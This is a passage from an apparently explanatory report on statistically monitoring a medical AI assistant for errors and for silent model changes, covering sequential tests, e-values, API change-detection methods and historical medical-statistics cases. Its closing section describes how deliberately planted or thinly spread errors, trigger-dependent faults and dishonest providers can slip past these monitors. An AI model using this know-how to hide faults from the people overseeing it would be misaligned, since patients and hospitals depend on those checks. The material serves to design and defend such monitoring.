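
as long as c is greater than μ. For example, if the hospital finds ten excessive doses in the first ten days, when 3.3 would be usual, the score is 4.3.

Because the test covers every possible increase, it needs a higher limit. For a 5% probability of a false alarm during a year with 120 expected errors, the limit is about 4.0, compared with 2.9 in Wald's test with a 10% probability of a miss. At the average pace, a tripled error rate reaches the limit in about nine days instead of seven, which is a small delay for a test that doesn't require guessing the size of the shift.

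This version works best if the fault exists when monitoring begins, as one would expect with a harmful vaccine. If the assistant first works normally for six months, the 60 excessive doses from that period make the later increase harder to detect, and the method takes about 39 days to reach the limit after the rate triples. A CUSUM that estimates the size of the increase from the data, such as the one Gomon and colleagues propose, avoids both problems.

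### Tests that allow any number of looks

Users of the maximized test must decide beforehand how long monitoring will last. With an anytime-valid test, they can check the result after every answer, stop at any moment, or continue for another year, and the limit on the false alarm rate still holds.

Many of these tests use e-values, which are easiest to understand through betting. A gambler starts with £1 and repeatedly bets that the error rate is above 0.2%. The e-value is the number of pounds the gambler holds. If the rate is 0.2%, the odds are fair, so the gambler can't expect to make money, whatever the strategy or the time of stopping. The probability that the e-value ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, a result the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. A tester who raises the alarm at 100 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 1%, even if monitoring never ends.

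Wald's likelihood ratio is such a bet. An excessive dose triples the gambler's money, and a sound answer reduces it by 0.4%. At the usual rate of excessive doses, the next answer multiplies the money by an average of 0.002 × 3 + 0.998 × 0.996, which is 1, so the bet is fair. If that rate triples, the money reaches £100 after about 11 days, ignoring overshoot.

If the size of the shift is unknown, the gambler can split the money between several bets. With 50p on a rise to 30 excessive doses a month and 50p on a rise to 12, it is enough for either stake to grow 200-fold. Detecting the rise to 30 then takes at most about 12 days instead of 11, and detecting the rise to 12 takes at most about 28 months instead of 24.5.

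E-values also make it easier to monitor many topics at once. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions a procedure called e-BH, which applies the Benjamini-Hochberg idea to e-values. With 400 topics and a false discovery rate of 10%, a topic reported alone needs an e-value of at least 4,000, which the dosing example would reach in about 20 days. Ten topics can be reported together if each has an e-value of at least 400. Unlike the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, e-BH is valid however much the topics overlap.

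Anytime-valid tests correct only for repeated checking of the results. If the hospital has set the usual error rate too low, or its patients have become more difficult to treat, the guaranteed limit on false alarms no longer holds.

### Errors present from the first day

All these methods need an expected number of errors. If the hospital estimates that number from the assistant's first months of use, the methods can't detect an error that was already present. For an assistant that has recommended 30 excessive doses a month since its introduction, the expected number would be 30. The score on a chart set to detect a tripling to 90 would stay close to zero for years. Similarly, if the assistant has always recommended drug A in 43% of answers, there is no change to detect.

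A hospital that regularly updates its baseline can make a similar mistake. Suppose it compares each month with the average of the previous 12, and the error rate grows by 2% of its current value every month. The rate triples in about four and a half years but is never more than about 13% above the baseline. A fixed baseline would reveal this growth, but legitimate changes, such as a new guideline, would also trigger alarms.

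An error present from the first day can be detected only by comparing the model's answers with an outside baseline. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, as a famous case of hidden harm in medical statistics shows.

### Harold Shipman's patients

Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner, killed patients from 1975 until his arrest in 1998. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. Most were older women, and many died at home, where a death attracted little suspicion.

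In 2001, Richard Baker compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed with the number expected from other local doctors. Spiegelhalter and Best report that he estimated 175 excess deaths among women and 49 among men, all aged 65 or over. The inquiry later investigated individual deaths and confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in this age group. The statistical comparison had measured the harm accurately without establishing how any one patient died.

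*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) examined when a sequential test would have raised the alarm about Shipman, using data on his patients aged 65 and over. The test would have done so in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group of doctors. By the end of 1985 he had killed about 64 people, and he was not arrested until 1998.

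Both dates depend on hindsight, because the researchers chose their limits already knowing that Shipman was guilty. Nobody could have run the test at the time either, as there were no usable data on death rates by doctor. *Following Shipman* (2003) is a better guide to what monitoring might achieve. In it, Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London applied CUSUM charts to data from 1993 to 1999 on general practitioners in five English health authorities.

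Spiegelhalter and Best report that death rates differed more than thirtyfold between doctors, even after the team adjusted for the patients' age. The data contained little else about how ill the patients were, so the team allowed for extra variation between doctors and for the number of doctors tested. Of 1,009 doctors, 12 crossed the alarm limit, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high rates.

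One correct alarm in 12 is a good result for such a rare crime, provided the investigations are discreet. With the same rate of false alarms, nearly 300 innocent doctors would have crossed the limit among the roughly 27,000 general practitioners in England and Wales. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore regard the charts as a screening tool that should lead to a cautious investigation in several stages.

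CUSUM charts have also helped find poor care as it happened. Since 2007, a system at Imperial College has sent English hospitals monthly alerts about high death rates for 122 diagnoses and procedures. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, a paper by the system's developers, credits it with a critical role in starting the investigation of Stafford Hospital, where inquiries found severe failings in emergency care. This is stronger evidence for monitoring than Shipman's case, because the alert came before anyone knew what the investigation would find.

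### How clusters of deaths have misled investigators

Similar statistics have also helped to convict an innocent person. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society by Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), describes the case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse. In 2004, an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders. At her original trial, a criminologist had testified that the probability of so many deaths coinciding with her shifts by chance was one in 342 million. Statisticians later put the probability at perhaps one in 25, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

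The criminologist got the figure of one in 342 million by multiplying three p-values, one for each hospital where the nurse had worked. This is wrong because the product shrinks with every hospital added. A nurse with an ordinary p-value of 0.5 at each of 20 hospitals would get a product of about one in a million. Fisher's method, the standard way to combine independent p-values, gives about one in 1.6 million for the three hospitals. That still looks damning, so most of the difference between the original figure and one in 25 must have come from the data and the model.

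Green and colleagues describe how such data can become biased. Once de Berk was under suspicion, hospital officials looked for other suspicious events during her shifts. Experts are also more likely to classify a death as suspicious if they know that a suspect was on duty, and these classifications then appear to confirm the suspicion. The same could happen in the dosing example. If reviewers who know about an alarm grade later answers more strictly and classify an additional 0.2% of them as excessive doses, the count doubles from 10 to 20 a month even though the assistant hasn't changed. Reviewers should therefore grade old and new answers in random order without knowing the dates.

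A real excess can also have an innocent cause. Deaths on de Berk's ward rose after managers began transferring babies with genetic defects there from intensive care. A rise in deaths among newborn babies in England coincided with a change in the supplier of milk formula. In one hospital, most deaths occurred in the morning, when most nurses were on duty, so full-time nurses there saw more deaths than they would have if deaths had been spread evenly over the day. A hospital that finds an excess in its answer log should check whether the patients, the questions or the format of the records changed at the same time.

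Coincidences are also more common than people expect when there are many places to look. Green and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 events fall at random over a year, there is a 93% chance that some day will have eight or more, although the chance for any particular day is below 1%. If an unusual count led the hospital to suspect an error, the same count can't also be independent evidence of it. The hospital has to check for the error in new answers, and in the dosing example one more month of answers would be enough.

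The probability that chance caused the excess also depends on how likely a fault was beforehand, so a small p-value does not give that probability. For example, the kidney topic might have had a 1% chance of having developed the suspected fault. An alarm at Wald's upper limit, where the data are 90 times as likely with the fault as without it, would raise that chance to only about 48%. Sabotage is much less likely beforehand than a software fault, so it would still be improbable after an alarm alone, even if the excess were certainly real.

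A count can show an excess without showing its cause, as in the case of Jane Bolding, an American nurse. An analysis found that cardiac arrests were 47.5 times as likely among her patients as among those of other nurses, and an expert put the odds of this happening by chance at one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her in 1988 because the figures showed that she was present but did not connect her with a criminal act. Shipman's prosecutors, by contrast, had evidence of altered wills, falsified medical records and lethal injections.

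The Royal Statistical Society recommends that expert panels independent of both the suspect and the employer supervise investigations into suspected misconduct by medical staff. A hospital that bought a language model, or the company that sold it, has a similar stake in how the model's errors are explained. In most other respects, a language model is easier to investigate than a nurse, and a false alarm wastes some working hours, whereas a false accusation against a nurse can lead to prison.

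### Published proposals for medical AI

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor clinical AI with tests whose error rates are known. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. Clinicians who check a tool's performance often do so manually and irregularly, and look at averages that can hide a decline in one group of patients.

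Dolin and colleagues propose testing in two stages. The hospital first tests whether the patients, or the relationship between their features and their diagnoses, have changed since it introduced the tool. If so, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, τ. The tolerance matters because with enough data even a trivial decline becomes statistically significant. For a language model, the first stage is a poor way to decide whether to run the second. If a software update removes the kidney values from long records, the doses become wrong, but the second test would not run because neither the patients nor the correct doses have changed. Dolin and colleagues deliberately limit their paper to predictive models and leave out language models.

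Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, question the assumption behind that first stage. A conventional risk model deteriorates as patients become less like those in its training data, but a language model never had one defined group of training patients. They propose monitoring abilities that several tasks share, such as summarizing, rather than each task separately. In their invented example, discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions each occasionally omit information. The pattern becomes significant only when the hospital combines the three, and the omissions occur because the model loses information when the input is too long.

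They report no results, but the advantage of combining tasks can be calculated. Suppose each of the three tasks usually has two such errors a month and now has three. With Wald's limits for 1% false alarms and 10% misses, one task would take about 21 months to reach the upper limit, and the three combined would take about seven. But if only one task has the fault, the combined count rises from six a month to seven, and a test set to detect a 50% increase would probably miss it. Choosing between broad and narrow drug categories involves the same compromise.

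Tests of actual charts on medical models are rare. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, simulated clinical risk models, not language models, for 16 diseases in three artificial populations. A CUSUM tracked the difference in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance. The researchers introduced a shift halfway through each of the 48 runs and tried three alarm limits, expressed in standard deviations (SD) of the normal variation:

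| Alarm limit | Shifts detected, of 48 | False alarms | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 SD | 41 | 59 | 1,800 patients |
| 6 SD | 40 | 27 | 3,000 patients |
| 8 SD | 38 | 11 | 3,400 patients |

Overall, the highest limit prevents 48 false alarms and misses only three more shifts, but the results differ greatly between populations. At 6 SD, all 27 false alarms came from one population, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The population with the seven missed shifts had noisier data, which led to a higher alarm limit, and no setting detected those shifts. Roy and colleagues conclude that a limit tuned on one population can't simply be used for another.

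With only three populations, it is hard to know how general this result is. The short calibration period may also partly explain it. Each run had 20 time windows before the shift, and the researchers monitored 12 of them for false alarms. If they used the other eight to estimate the normal variation, as these numbers suggest, the estimate would typically be off by about a quarter. A hospital with years of answers could estimate the variation more accurately, but it would have the same problem with a newly installed assistant.

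### Incident reports, logs and legal duties

Hospitals that don't monitor answers systematically depend on people noticing errors. ECRI, a US patient safety organization, has collected reports about medical devices through its Problem Reporting Network since 1972, and the network now also covers errors involving AI. Staff can report an incorrect output even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found.

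In ECRI's survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and informal to measure how common errors are, but the large share of unsure respondents illustrates the weakness of voluntary reporting. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) describes how Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority has begun to look for AI in its existing incident reports.

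Incident reports work best for errors that are obvious once someone sees them. In the dosing example, if clinicians recognized and reported one excessive dose in 20, the network would receive three reports every two months instead of one. Incident reports also share the weaknesses of side-effect reports.

A complete log avoids these weaknesses. MedLog, an open protocol from a Harvard group, creates a record each time someone uses an AI model. According to Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, the record includes the model, the user, the patient or other target, the input and the output. Software can later add the patient's outcome and the user's feedback on the answer. A hospital with such records could compare error rates between versions of the model.

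Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026) reports four pilots in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. They covered deterioration in intensive care, tetanus progression, reporting on the quality of sepsis care, and whether patients keep their appointments. Logs from the appointment pilot showed that predictions became less accurate during severe weather. The pilots are good evidence that hospitals can collect such logs in different settings, but none tested whether a log reveals a small error in medical advice.

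MedLog also allows hospitals to save storage by recording only a sample of events, but this delays the detection of rare errors. If the hospital kept a random tenth of the answers in the dosing example, the test would take about three and a half months to reach Wald's upper limit at the tripled error rate, instead of ten and a half days. Keeping every answer about high-risk topics and sampling the rest would avoid most of this delay.

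Legal duties to monitor a product depend largely on whether it counts as a medical device. According to Dolin and colleagues, the FDA's guidance on software as a medical device emphasizes continued evaluation with statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. Article 88 also requires them to report statistically significant increases in certain non-serious incidents, but lets them choose the statistical method. In June 2025, Great Britain strengthened its rules for monitoring devices after sale.

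This system has a large gap in its coverage of general-purpose chatbots. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* points out that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok are not regulated as medical devices, although people ask them medical questions.

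## Testing whether the model itself has changed

Grading answers for correctness is the most laborious part of monitoring. A hospital can avoid it by testing only whether the assistant still answers as it used to. The tester compares today's answers with those from an earlier date or from a trusted copy of the model.

Most hospitals reach a model through an API, a connection that sends each question to a provider's computers and returns the answer. The provider can change the model without telling anyone. It might fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), quantize it (store its numbers with fewer digits to reduce computing costs), or replace it with a different model.

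### A permutation test on eight answers

Suppose a tester asks the assistant the same question four times in January and four times in June, and counts the words in each answer:

| | Words in each answer | Average |
|---|---|---|
| January | 50, 54, 57, 61 | 55.5 |
| June | 59, 64, 66, 71 | 65.0 |

The June answers are 9.5 words longer on average, but chance might explain that. Deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution is called the two-sample problem. If the assistant has not changed, the months are arbitrary labels, and every division of the eight answers into two groups of four was equally likely. There are 70 such divisions, and in four of them the averages differ by 9.5 words or more. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or 0.057, which is just too high to report a change at the 5% level. With hundreds of answers there are too many divisions to list, so a program shuffles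 the labels at random instead, perhaps 1,000 times.

A permutation test works with any measure of difference, but it finds only changes that affect the measure. If the assistant had switched from drug A to drug B in answers of the same length, this test would miss it. The published tests differ mainly in what they measure:

| Test | Access needed | Effort or cost | Smallest change detected | Error rates |
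|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text features | Answers | 22,000 texts per sample | Four-point change in a mix of two models | No false alarm in 5 comparisons |
| Kernel test | Answers | 250 answers, under $1 | Fine-tuning, one pass over 1,000 examples | Median power 77% at a 5% false alarm rate |
| First-token probabilities | Token probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly checks | One fine-tuning step | AUC 0.915 |
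| Border inputs | Answers | $2.20 a year, hourly checks | One fine-tuning step | AUC 0.90 |
| Rank-based test | Answers and a copy of the model | 100 answers, plus 10,000 from the copy | Fine-tuning, one pass over 500 examples | False alarms 6% to 9% on a different chip |
| Behavioural shift test | Answers from both versions and a way to score them | Hundreds of prompts | Loss of safety training, mildest version | Nearly 80% detected, false alarms below 5% |

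The AUC here is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test result than an unchanged one. The two AUCs come from different collections of changed models, so the small gap between them means little. The yearly costs assume the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

### Comparing the text

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of texts by features such as word count, sentiment and how predictable the wording is to GPT-2, an older model. For each feature, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions, for example between the shares of texts with at most 100 words. The researchers collected 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from each of two OpenAI models and mixed them in different proportions, as might happen if a provider replaced its model during the test. When the test used predictability,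 a change of four or five percentage points in the mix was significant, but a change of one point was not.

The real limit is probably somewhat higher. For the one-point changes, the largest gap was 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points, but chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.8 points between separate collections of this size. The collections must therefore have shared most of their texts, which removes much of the chance variation. A tester with two separate collections would sometimes miss a four-point change.

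A more economical method is to compare the wording itself. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, which is a word or part of a word. This count is the kernel, a measure of similarity. From it they calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = average similarity within the old answers + average similarity within the new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

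If the model has not changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. Suppose that two answers from the same date agree in 30 of 50 positions on average, but an old and a new answer agree in only 26. The MMD is then 30 + 30 − 2 × 26 = 8, and a permutation test can show whether chance would often produce a value that high.

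Gao and colleagues used 25 short passages from Wikipedia and had each model continue every passage ten times. The power of 77% is the median across several kinds of quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the wording). The test was much less able to detect the mildest quantization, to 16 bits per number. They then tested 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had released, and some differed as much as if the provider had substituted another company's model.

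### Watching a single token

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then draws one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer, so a tester can see a change in those probabilities almost directly. If the probability of a particular first word fell from 60% to 58%, a tester who had only the answers would need about 9,500 from before the change and 9,500 from after it to detect the difference with 80% power.

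Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the model the single letter "x" and request one token. The token probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests, partly because the provider's computers process each request together with others. They therefore average the values over ten requests on each occasion and apply a permutation test to the difference between occasions. They tried this on 290 altered copies of five small models, on which the kernel test had an AUC of only 0.67. Their test was less able to detect changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts far fewer of the model's numbers. In one model, a single step of LoRA changed these numbers about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

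Hourly monitoring of 189 commercial services for more than four months found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. No provider confirmed any of them. An hourly test at the 5% level would produce about 440 false alarms a year for each service, so a result counted as a suspected change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This high threshold made the monitoring much less sensitive than the benchmark figures suggest. The method also can't be used on many models, since only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned the probabilities it needs.

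*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without token probabilities. The method sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, to zero, so the model should always choose the most probable token. Most prompts then produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost tied, and tiny fluctuations in the computation decide between them. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the two tokens no longer appears.

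To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. The tester then collects 50 reference answers to each and later compares them with three new ones. A single border input is not enough, because if both tokens are equally likely, three answers will be identical a quarter of the time. Raising the alarm whenever a token is missing would therefore give a false alarm rate of 25%. To reduce this problem, the tester averages the differences over five prompts.

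In 23 days of daily checks on 53 services, the researchers found eight changes that lasted at least four days. One of them matches a public announcement by the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. This is the best evidence so far that such monitoring finds real changes in commercial services. The researchers found border inputs for only 78% of the 131 services they searched, so the method is not suitable for every service.

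### When only some requests go to a different model

A provider may send only some of its requests to a different model, for example because its computers are busy or because of a mistake. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded the answers of its Claude models and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues.

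Such a mixture could produce the dosing example. If a fifth of the requests about kidney patients reached a version that recommends an excessive dose 2.2% of the time, and the rest reached the normal version, which does so 0.2% of the time, the overall rate would be 0.6%.

A change is much harder to detect when only some of the answers come from the other model. If that share is q, the average difference shrinks to q times its full size. The MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks to q² times its full size. If a fifth of the answers come from the other model, the MMD falls to 4% of its full size, and the tester needs about 25 times as many answers.

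In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed the answers of two large Llama models with those of copies quantized to 8 bits. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized copy, the power of a kernel test to detect the change fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate, so the test did no better than chance. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantized copy.

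That last result is hard to reconcile with the median of 77% in Gao and colleagues' experiments, although their median also covers watermarks and cruder quantization. Cai and colleagues' other results suggest that 8-bit copies are hard to recognise from text. They trained several classifiers to distinguish the answers of original and quantized models, and all were right about half the time, no better than chance.

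*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to detect partial substitution. The tester needs to run a copy of the model locally, which excludes models that only their developers can run. For each of 100 prompts, the tester obtains one answer from the provider and 100 from the local copy. A program scores each answer by how far down its tokens are in the local copy's list of likely next tokens, then ranks the provider's answer among the 100 local ones.

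If the provider runs the same model, each of the provider's answers is equally likely to have any rank, so about ten of 100 answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. If 30 fall in the tenth with the most surprising wording, the provider is probably running something else. The Cramér–von Mises test compares the observed ranks with an even distribution and gives a p-value.

To measure the effect of partial substitution, Zhu and colleagues averaged the power over all shares of substituted answers from 0% to 100%:

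| Substitute | Rank-based test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| Copies quantized to 4 bits | 39% to 64% | 21% to 63% |
| Copies quantized to 8 bits | 5% to 13% | 4% to 16% |
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules | 86% to 90% | 75% to 82% |

The rank-based test is clearly better at detecting some substitutes, but neither test reliably detects an 8-bit copy. The rank-based test also uses each prompt only once and works with ordinary questions, so a dishonest provider would find it harder to recognise the test and answer it with the right model. The researchers did not try the test against a provider who knows how it works.

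### From "changed" to "harmful"

Many changes are harmless. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the beginning of each answer from a Mistral model, which shifted every character by one position, and the kernel test reported a difference in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, it reported one in 21% of trials. When they ran the same three models on another type of graphics chip, the test also reported a difference more often than intended, in 8% to 14% of trials instead of 5%. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to two models through several providers and on their own computers, with the models set to always choose the most probable token. The providers' answers never exactly matched those from their own computers.

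Even a large difference in wording is weak evidence of a difference in quality. On programming tasks, where a computer can check the answers, Gao and colleagues found that the MMD explained only 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed.

An alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to repeat the graded tests. At the rate of suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025, a hospital with one assistant would have to do this about once a year, which seems manageable. Some providers would require more frequent tests. When the researchers asked Nebius AI about suspected changes, it declined to give details but said it makes changes regularly.

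The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on one subject usually affects answers on others, because it alters numbers throughout the model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code and could detect the difference in its continuations of Wikipedia passages. A medical fault caused by fine-tuning might therefore show up even in the response to the letter "x". But a fault can also lie outside the model. If a software update cuts the kidney values out of long patient records, the model and its response to "x" stay the same.

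The test will also pass a model that was already faulty when the tester collected the reference answers, just as monitoring over time misses an error present from the first day. If the hospital suspects the provider, a copy from the model's developer is a better reference, but it will contain any fault in the developer's original.

### Medical prompts and a behaviour score

A change in the model may not be harmful, but a test can reveal more about harm if its prompts resemble the model's medical use. The choice of prompts affected how many services failed in Gao and colleagues' tests. Among the services that ran the two smallest Llama models, three failed with Wikipedia passages, five with programming tasks and five with everyday instructions. To look for dosing errors, a tester should send complete records of kidney patients through the assistant itself, so that the test includes the software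 around the model.

Using medical prompts alone isn't enough, because a test of wording gives a wrong dose no more weight than any other change in wording. Changing "2.5 mg" to "5 mg" affects one or two tokens, while a new opening phrase can shift every position in the answer.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares scores instead of wording. Both versions of the model answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1 for the behaviour being tested. For the preference example, the score could be 1 if the answer recommends drug A and 0 otherwise. The tester then bets on the difference between the old and new scores, as in the anytime-valid tests for monitoring over time, using a small neural network to choose the bets. The tester raises the alarm when the stake has grown 20-fold, which limits the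 false alarm rate to 5%.

The test also has a tolerance, ε, for differences too small to matter. After each prompt, the program divides the stake by e^ε, so the bets make money in the long run only if the difference is larger than the tolerance. Suppose the new version, asked 1,000 questions about anticoagulants, changes 50 answers from drug B to drug A and 20 from A to B. With no tolerance, the best possible bet would reach the alarm limit after about 450 questions on average. With a tolerance of 0.0038, it would take about 1,050 questions. Richter and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.0038 in one experiment because they measured that difference when they ran the same model with other sampling settings.

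The same tolerance would hide the dosing example completely, because the rate of excessive doses rises by only 0.4 percentage points and the average gain from each bet would be smaller than the deduction. A hospital therefore has to choose the tolerance according to how serious the error is. It also needs a reliable way to score the answers, which is easy for drug names but has the same grading problem as before for doses.

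Richter and colleagues tried the test on toxic language and translation. They removed the safety training of three models by fine-tuning and saved ten versions of each along the way. The test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of trials with up to 2,000 prompts. It needed about 100 prompts to distinguish Llama 3 from a model that translates much better.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and its answers became more toxic each time. The most toxic version was trained to describe computer code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a model fine-tuned specifically to refuse fewer requests. A hospital should therefore check the model's dosing answers after every update, even updates supposedly unrelated to medicine.

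The experiments with all these tests used general-purpose models and prompts mostly from Wikipedia, everyday chats, programming and mathematics. The tests' power may therefore be different for a medical assistant, whose answers may vary more or less from one request to the next. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a planted error that appears only in response to a certain trigger.

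## What deliberate concealment does to the statistics

A planted error that appears only under certain conditions can pass a comparison of two model versions. But to do harm it has to reach patients, and the log records the answers that reach them. This suggests a simple argument for why counting should work even against someone who wants to hide an error:

1. An error that harms many patients must produce many faulty answers.
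2. Those answers are in the log.
3. With enough answers, a test can detect a shift of any size.

If all of this is true, anyone who counts for long enough will find the error, however innocent each case looks. The argument works fairly well for accidental errors, because a software bug doesn't adapt to what the hospital checks. But someone who hides an error deliberately can adapt to those checks, and every step of the argument has a weakness.

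### Twenty errors, spread thinly

The third step is the most mathematical, so we can test it directly with the dosing example. The table shows what happens if the 20 extra errors a month spread beyond the kidney patients to other answers, assuming perfect grading.

| Answers that share the 20 extra errors | Expected | Observed | Standard deviations above expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (kidney patients only) | 10 | 30 | 6.3 |
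| 20,000 | 40 | 60 | 3.2 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 120 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 (all answers) | 200 | 220 | 1.4 |

The harm is the same in every row, but in the last row, chance alone would produce a count at least as high in about one month in 12. A test at the 5% level would detect the excess in only about 30% of months. Disproportionality analysis wouldn't help, because it can't detect an error that all topics share.

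More data helps, and four months of answers are enough for 80% power. But this assumes that the hospital knows the usual error rate to well within a tenth of its value, which is difficult. If patients who take ten or more drugs have an error rate of 1.1%, against 0.1% for others, a rise in their share from 10% to 12% also lifts the monthly error count from 200 to 220. Waiting longer doesn't show whether deliberate errors or a change in patients caused the rise, because more data doesn't correct a wrong baseline.

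With the error-prone grader from the earlier calculations, the wait for 80% power would be about 14 years instead of four months.

Pooling data is a better remedy than waiting. If 100 hospitals use the same assistant and each has 20 extra errors a month, the total is 22,000 against 20,000 expected, an excess of 14 standard deviations. An excess becomes noticeable at about two standard deviations, and the standard deviation grows with the square root of the expected count. One hospital could therefore overlook about 28 extra errors a month, while 100 hospitals that pooled their counts could overlook about 280, or fewer than three each. The argument from volume is strongest when someone counts errors across all the hospitals affected. However, the total number of errors that can go unnoticed still grows with the number of patients, and detecting a 10% excess across 100 hospitals still requires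 a baseline accurate to a few per cent.

### Higher criticism

Errors are harder to detect when a modest number of topics each have a small excess than when the errors are confined to one topic or spread over everything, because no topic stands out and the total hardly changes.

The statistician John Tukey suggested a test for this situation in 1976, in lecture notes that contain a story about a young psychologist. The psychologist has run 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would give 12.5. Tukey's idea was to test the number of significant results, with the statistic

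HC = √n × (share of tests significant at 5% − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

For the psychologist, this is −0.4. A value of 2 or more would suggest that the set of tests contains a real effect, even if no single test is convincing. Tukey called this higher criticism.

Suppose 100 hospitals pool 10 million answers on 400 equal topics, so each topic has 50 expected errors with a standard deviation of about 7. In 20 of the topics, the true average has risen to 64. Treating the counts as bell curves, and allowing each method a false alarm rate of 2%, one can compare three ways to look for the fault:

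| Method | Power |
|---|---|
| Count all errors together | 49% |
| Look for a single topic with a very high count | 47% |
| Count the topics with a p-value below 0.01 | 83% |

In the last row, chance would give four such topics on average, and the fault raises the average to about 11. About four of the 11 would have no fault, but the test doesn't show which, so clinicians would have to read the errors in all of them.

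The 1% level in this example was a convenient choice, and a different level might work better for another fault. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) removed the need to choose. Its method calculates Tukey's statistic at every significance level up to some maximum and takes the highest value. Trying so many levels only slightly raises the statistic that chance produces, which is typically about √(2 ln ln n), or 2.3 for a million tests and 2.5 for ten billion. One of the paper's motivating examples was covert communication, where a hidden signal slightly raises the power at a few unknown radio frequencies.

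They also describe exactly where detection becomes impossible. Let n be the number of tests, of which n^(1−β) contain a shift, and let the size of each shift be √(2r ln n) standard deviations. As n grows, every test fails if r is below

- β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1

This holds even for a tester who knows in advance how many shifts there are and how large they are, but not where. Above the boundary, higher criticism succeeds without that knowledge. Applied to a search of 20,000 combinations of topic and error type, the formulas give these limits:

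| Combinations with a shift | Every test fails below | Methods that need one very strong result fail below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 SD | 1.4 SD |
| 50 | 1.4 SD | 1.7 SD |
| 10 | 2.3 SD | 2.3 SD |
| 3 | 3.0 SD | 3.0 SD |

The last column applies to the Bonferroni correction and, according to Donoho and Jin, to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Higher criticism is therefore worth adding when dozens of combinations may be affected, but in this theory it has no advantage when only a few are. If the errors are spread over far more than about 140 combinations (the square root of 20,000), the plain total is a good test again.

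These limits are exact only for an infinite number of tests, and faults can be much harder to detect in real data. Donoho and Jin calculated one case on the detectable side of the boundary, in which a thousand of a million tests are shifted by about 1.2 standard deviations. The fault raises the statistic at the most informative level to only 1.6, less than the 2.3 that chance typically produces. With ten billion tests, the fault raises it to 2.3 and chance typically produces 2.5, so the fault would still be hard to see.

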